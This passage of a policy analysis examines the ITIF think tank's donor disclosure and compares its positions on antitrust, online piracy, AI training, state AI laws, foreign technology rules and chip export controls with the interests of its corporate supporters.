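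Written rules do not guarantee independence. In 2016 the New York Times reported that Brookings had a "practice of assuring that donors would see results from their contributions". But publishing the rules lets outsiders hold an institute to them. ITIF's critics cannot do this because they haven't seen its code.

### ITIF's disclosure against a proposed rule

The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* recommends a law that would make nonprofits seeking to influence policy name every corporate or government donor above $10,000. ITIF already comes close to complying voluntarily, since it uses the same threshold and the law would not require it to publish amounts. The only doubt is about its one anonymous donor, which ITIF would have to name if it is a company but not if it is an individual or a private foundation. ITIF could remove the doubt by saying that, like Brookings, it refuses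 anonymity to companies and governments.

The Quincy Institute also scores think tanks on their transparency, from zero to five stars. Applying its questions to ITIF's list gives this result:

| Question | ITIF | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a public list of donors? | Yes | 1 |
| Is it free of anonymous donors of $10,000 or more? | No | 0 |
| Does the think tank update it every year? | Apparently | 1 |
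| Does it give exact amounts (worth two stars)? | No | 0 |
| If not, does it group donors into at least four ranges? | No | 0 |

Two stars would put ITIF among the "partially transparent" think tanks, the largest group in the Quincy Institute's study of 50 leading American think tanks. Another 18 of the 50 named no donors. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) similarly reports that only 35% of the North American think tanks surveyed disclosed their funding sources. ITIF is therefore more open than many of its peers.

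A list on a website also helps only people who think to look for it. The Quincy Institute wants journalists to report conflicts of interest when they quote think tanks on foreign policy, and stricter disclosure from congressional witnesses. Gizmodo made similar complaints about ITIF. It objected in 2017 to news articles that quoted ITIF without mentioning its donors, and in 2021 to a letter that asked Congress to reject two bills but didn't mention that companies affected by them were paying ITIF.

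## Do ITIF's positions match its donors' interests?

ITIF's positions mostly suit the large technology companies that fund it. The clearest exceptions are online piracy, where it sided with the film industry against Google and Facebook, and AI regulation, where it disagrees with Anthropic.

| Issue | ITIF's position | Supporters it suits | Supporters on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | Against new rules aimed at the largest technology firms | Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft | Possibly their rivals, such as Walmart |
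| Online piracy | For blocking pirate sites | Motion Picture Association, Walt Disney, Comcast | Alphabet, Meta |
| AI training | For letting developers use copyrighted works | AI developers | Media companies |
| State AI laws | For a federal law that overrides them | Alphabet, Meta | Anthropic |
| Foreign technology rules | Against those that mainly hit US firms | Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Coupang | Few, if any |
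| Chip export controls | Against broad controls | NVIDIA and other chip makers | Anthropic |

### Antitrust

In October 2020, the Democratic staff of a House subcommittee published a report of more than 400 pages on the market power of Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple. ITIF replied the same month with Atkinson's *Seventeen Flaws in the Cicilline Antitrust Report on Competition in Digital Markets* (2020). The staff had written that early-stage funding for startups had fallen sharply, but Atkinson pointed out that their own source showed small venture deals rising from 975 in 2008 to 2,768 in 2018. He also thought they had defined markets too narrowly, arguing that Amazon competes with all retailers, not just online ones, and that social networks compete with television, radio and anything else that takes up people's attention.

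The deeper disagreement was about the purpose of antitrust law. Atkinson sees competition as a means to economic welfare, so he does not think more of it is always better. He argued that the big technology firms can spend so much on research because of their size and market power. In 2019, Alphabet ranked first in the world for research spending, Microsoft third, Apple sixth and Facebook eleventh.

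ITIF's *Five Persistent Myths About Big Tech* took the same line in September 2025, calling the claim of entrenched monopoly power "easily refuted" because the big companies compete with one another in areas such as cloud computing, digital advertising and mobile devices. But rivalry in cloud computing does not refute a finding of monopoly in search. By then two federal judges had found Google to be an illegal monopolist, one in online search and the other in advertising technology. ITIF mentioned the "monumental antitrust cases" against these companies but not the rulings. As Hendrix (2026) notes in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, neither judge broke up the company, so Google's critics did not get everything they wanted.

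In October 2025 ITIF followed up with *Tip of the Iceberg*, a report in which one of its analysts credited five big technology companies with spending more on research than most countries do (Aka, 2025).

The pattern is still clear in ITIF's latest work. Its *Antitrust* page lists ten items from 19 October to 20 November 2026, and four of them each defend a single supporter. ITIF defended Amazon against a New Jersey lawsuit over its delivery system and Google against the charge that it forces AI on schools, and objected to measures that Britain's competition authority had proposed for Apple and Microsoft. Four more items are about South Korea, where ITIF opposes new rules for online platforms and caps on the fees of food delivery apps. Coupang, also a supporter, runs one of the country's main delivery apps.

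Some ITIF supporters could gain from antitrust action against others. Walmart competes with Amazon, and Microsoft's search engine competes with Google's. ITIF's position goes against these interests, but Walmart and Microsoft are also large enough to dislike rules based on company size.

ITIF accepts that antitrust law applies to its supporters. It wrote in 2025 that technology companies should "by no means be excluded from scrutiny", and Atkinson wrote in 2020 that the government could prosecute Google if it had changed its search results to harm Pinterest. These are concessions about hypothetical conduct. Support for an actual case against a supporter, such as the one over Google's search business, would be much better evidence of independence.

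### Copyright

In the best-known case of ITIF opposing technology companies that fund it, the group supported two anti-piracy bills in 2011. The bills grew out of one introduced in 2010 by Senators Patrick Leahy and Orrin Hatch. ITIF (2011) supported that earlier bill in a statement, saying the bill included several recommendations from a 2009 ITIF report. Castro argued that the bill would cut off pirate sites' income as well as access to them.

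The 2011 versions were the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate and the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House. Both bills relied on internet companies for enforcement. Under SOPA, the Justice Department could have ordered search engines to block links to a site it judged to be helping piracy, according to MapLight's *Sponsors of SOPA Act Pulled in 4 Times as Much in Contributions*. Castro defended the bills in ITIF's *PIPA/SOPA* (2011).

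Hollywood and Silicon Valley were on opposite sides of the bill. *Hollywood, Silicon Valley spar over online piracy bill* (Lefkow, 2011) reported that Google alone faced five supporters of the bill at a House hearing in November 2011. The bill's backers included the Motion Picture Association of America, Comcast and Disney. Nine internet companies, including Google and Facebook, wrote to Congress against it, according to *Opposition To SOPA Continues To Grow* (Falzone, 2011). Representative Anna Eshoo also urged the House to reject it. By 2015 she and Hatch were honorary co-chairs of ITIF, so its political allies, like its donors, had been divided.

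In January 2012, congressional leaders moved to drop a much-criticised part of the bills, which would have made internet providers stop directing users to pirate sites. ITIF (2012) predicted that this would not satisfy most critics, who in its view opposed the bills "on the basis of mistaken beliefs". The San Francisco Chronicle reported that month that ITIF acknowledged being at odds with many of its supporters. Congress shelved both bills within days. ITIF's *10 Years After SOPA/PIPA* (2022) reviewed 33 countries that allow the blocking of pirate sites, concluded that blocking reduced piracy without harming civil rights, and recommended that Congress let copyright owners seek court orders to block such sites.

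However, the film association was giving ITIF money in the same years, so ITIF was not opposing all its donors. ITIF had published its piracy proposals before the first gift that Gizmodo counted, but the count starts in 2011, and the association may have given before then.

The same two industries disagree about training AI on copyrighted works. Developers want to use books, music and films without asking, while media companies want consent and payment. Universal Music sued Anthropic over song lyrics in 2023, and both are now ITIF supporters. Castro sided with the developers that year, arguing that they should be free to train AI on copyrighted works they had obtained legally, because people also learn from works they read or hear.

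ITIF's positions on piracy and AI training are compatible. Pirate sites distribute copies of a film, whereas an AI model trained on it usually doesn't, and ITIF says that "longstanding intellectual property concerns" still apply on digital platforms. Even so, ITIF sided with its media donors on piracy and its technology donors on AI training.

### State AI laws and safety rules

The main dispute over AI law in the US is whether a federal law should override state laws (pre-emption). In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on new and existing state AI rules, then dropped it from a spending bill. ITIF's *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children’s Safety* (2026) called dropping the ban a mistake. ITIF argues that conflicting state laws slow innovation and that existing laws are flexible enough to govern AI. Its *The White House AI Order Sends the Right Message* (2025)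 supported a presidential order against state AI laws. In June 2026 ITIF asked Congress to pass pre-emption separately, not in a deal that would also advance bills it considered flawed on children's online safety and on digital copies of people's voices and faces.

ITIF is less hostile to safety rules than this might suggest. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a catastrophic safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people's lives are in danger. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers. In *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right*, written for ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2025) praised the incident reports and the whistleblower protections. She criticised the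 revenue threshold because it is based on a company's size instead of its risk. But her main objection was that a state had passed the law. She wrote that it could have been a net benefit as a federal statute.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would require developers of the most advanced models to be transparent, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, and would restrict state laws for three years. Writing for the centre, Maldonado (2026) welcomed the draft's main parts in *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, but wanted stronger independent reviews and a computing threshold that would change over time. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the draft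 "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating".

Some of ITIF's biggest corporate supporters agree with it on pre-emption. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress in August 2025 to block state AI rules. Microsoft's position was less clear. The Financial Times reported that June that lobbyists for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt the ten-year ban, but Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly criticised the idea.

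Anthropic is on the other side. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year ban, and the company endorsed SB 53 before it passed, according to Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a political group that opposes federal efforts to override state AI rules, Reuters reported.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a federal law under which the government could block the release of dangerous models and independent evaluators would review developers' safety work. Anthropic (2026) says Congress should not override state laws unless it passes a law at least this strong. Even then, it wants the federal law to override state laws only on the specific safety functions it takes over. The proposal also exempts developers below certain levels of revenue and research spending,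 which conflicts with ITIF's belief that rules should not depend on a company's size.

Supporters of pre-emption have not yet won. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the most advanced models. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported in late November that technology companies had lost the fight in the Senate.

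### Foreign rules and chip exports

ITIF campaigns against what it calls "non-tariff attacks", foreign measures that look neutral but fall almost entirely on American companies because of how governments design or enforce them. In October 2026, *Comments of ITIF* (Balbontin and Nagrath, 2026) asked the US Trade Representative to give such measures their own section in its yearly report on trade barriers. It counted $21.7 billion in fines that foreign governments imposed on US technology companies from 2018 to July 2026.

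Their main target was the EU's Digital Markets Act. If talks don't win equal treatment for American companies, they want a Section 301 investigation, which can lead to US tariffs or other penalties for unfair trade practices. They also criticised a Brazilian bill that the country's government expects to cover only five to ten companies, mostly American.

Balbontin and Nagrath reported that South Korea's average fine on US companies was 21 times its average fine on Korean ones between 2016 and 2025. This does not prove bias, because the companies may have done different things and fines often rise with a company's revenue. The gap remained when they left out cases of abuse of market dominance. That check addresses the type of offence but not the size of the companies.

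Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Coupang all benefit from this campaign. Media supporters can benefit too. ITIF objects to a Canadian law that makes large streaming services pay for Canadian content. In May 2026, Canada's regulator raised the required contribution from 5% to 15% of their Canadian revenue, though the government ordered a review the next month. Disney, Amazon and Apple all run streaming services, so media and technology supporters share an interest here. It is hard to name a supporter that clearly loses, though Samsung and the German chip maker Infineon might if a trade dispute led to tariffs on their products.

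Chip export controls divide the donors. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported that Amodei supported controls on advanced chips to counter China. NVIDIA, which sells those chips, has argued that controls cost American companies sales and help their Chinese competitors.

ITIF's position on chip exports has been closer to NVIDIA's than to Anthropic's. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. Castro warned that countries forced to choose between the US and China might choose China, because only the US was threatening to cut them off. NVIDIA opposed the rule, while Anthropic supported it and wanted parts of it tightened. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. In November 2025, ITIF warned that losing the Chinese market would reduce American chip makers' sales and therefore their research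 budgets. Seven chip makers and the Semiconductor Industry Association are on the supporters list, so ITIF's position suits more of its supporters than it displeases.

### What the pattern can prove

ITIF's agreement with its donors on antitrust and foreign rules is poor evidence that they influence it, because its principles alone would probably lead it to oppose a law like the Digital Markets Act. The companies may have chosen to fund ITIF because it already agreed with them, but its publications could look exactly the same if they had persuaded it to take its position.

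Disagreement with donors is better evidence, but it also has limits. ITIF's position on the piracy bills shows that it doesn't always side with the technology companies that fund it, but it doesn't rule out donor influence, because the film industry was funding ITIF too. ITIF has 61 supporters in industries that often conflict, so almost any position will please some and annoy others. A stronger test of independence would be a position that hurt nearly every supporter with a stake in the question.

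If ITIF changed a position soon after a donor started or stopped giving, donor influence would be the more likely explanation. But its position on piracy stayed much the same from 2009 to at least 2022.

Anthropic is a more recent test. It was on ITIF's latest list, which presumably covers fiscal 2026. During that year, ITIF criticised SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, and backed the presidential order against state AI laws. ITIF was still calling for pre-emption in June 2026, so Anthropic's funding, whatever its size, had not changed ITIF's position on state AI laws.

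ITIF may have moved towards Anthropic's position on audits. This is the closest thing to a change of position around the time of a gift, but the evidence is weak. In October 2025, Omaar preferred SB 53 to an earlier California bill that would have required yearly outside audits "against rigid safety mandates". Eight months later, Maldonado listed independent audits by licensed reviewers among "the right building blocks" for a federal law. Anthropic also wants outside evaluation. But Omaar may have objected to the rigid mandates more than to the audits, and the federal draft also offered the pre-emption that ITIF wanted. It is also unclear when Anthropic first gave to ITIF.

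Atkinson's work before 2006 is more helpful to ITIF. At the Progressive Policy Institute, he co-wrote a paper in 2000 that treated the music-sharing service Napster as a piracy problem and called on Congress to revisit digital copyright law. The next year he accused established middlemen of using regulation to hold back online competitors. Two of ITIF's main themes, protecting copyright online and opposing rules that shield older businesses from new technology, are thus older than ITIF. This supports the view that donors chose ITIF because they already agreed with it, although the Progressive Policy Institute belonged to a political network that also took corporate money. His earlier work can't explain ITIF's positions on questions that arose later, such as state AI laws.

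Internal records would be the most direct evidence, since they might show a donor asking for changes to a draft or an analyst refusing to make them. ITIF has no legal duty to publish its correspondence with donors. The public learned of the New America president's email to Barry Lynn because the New York Times reported it.
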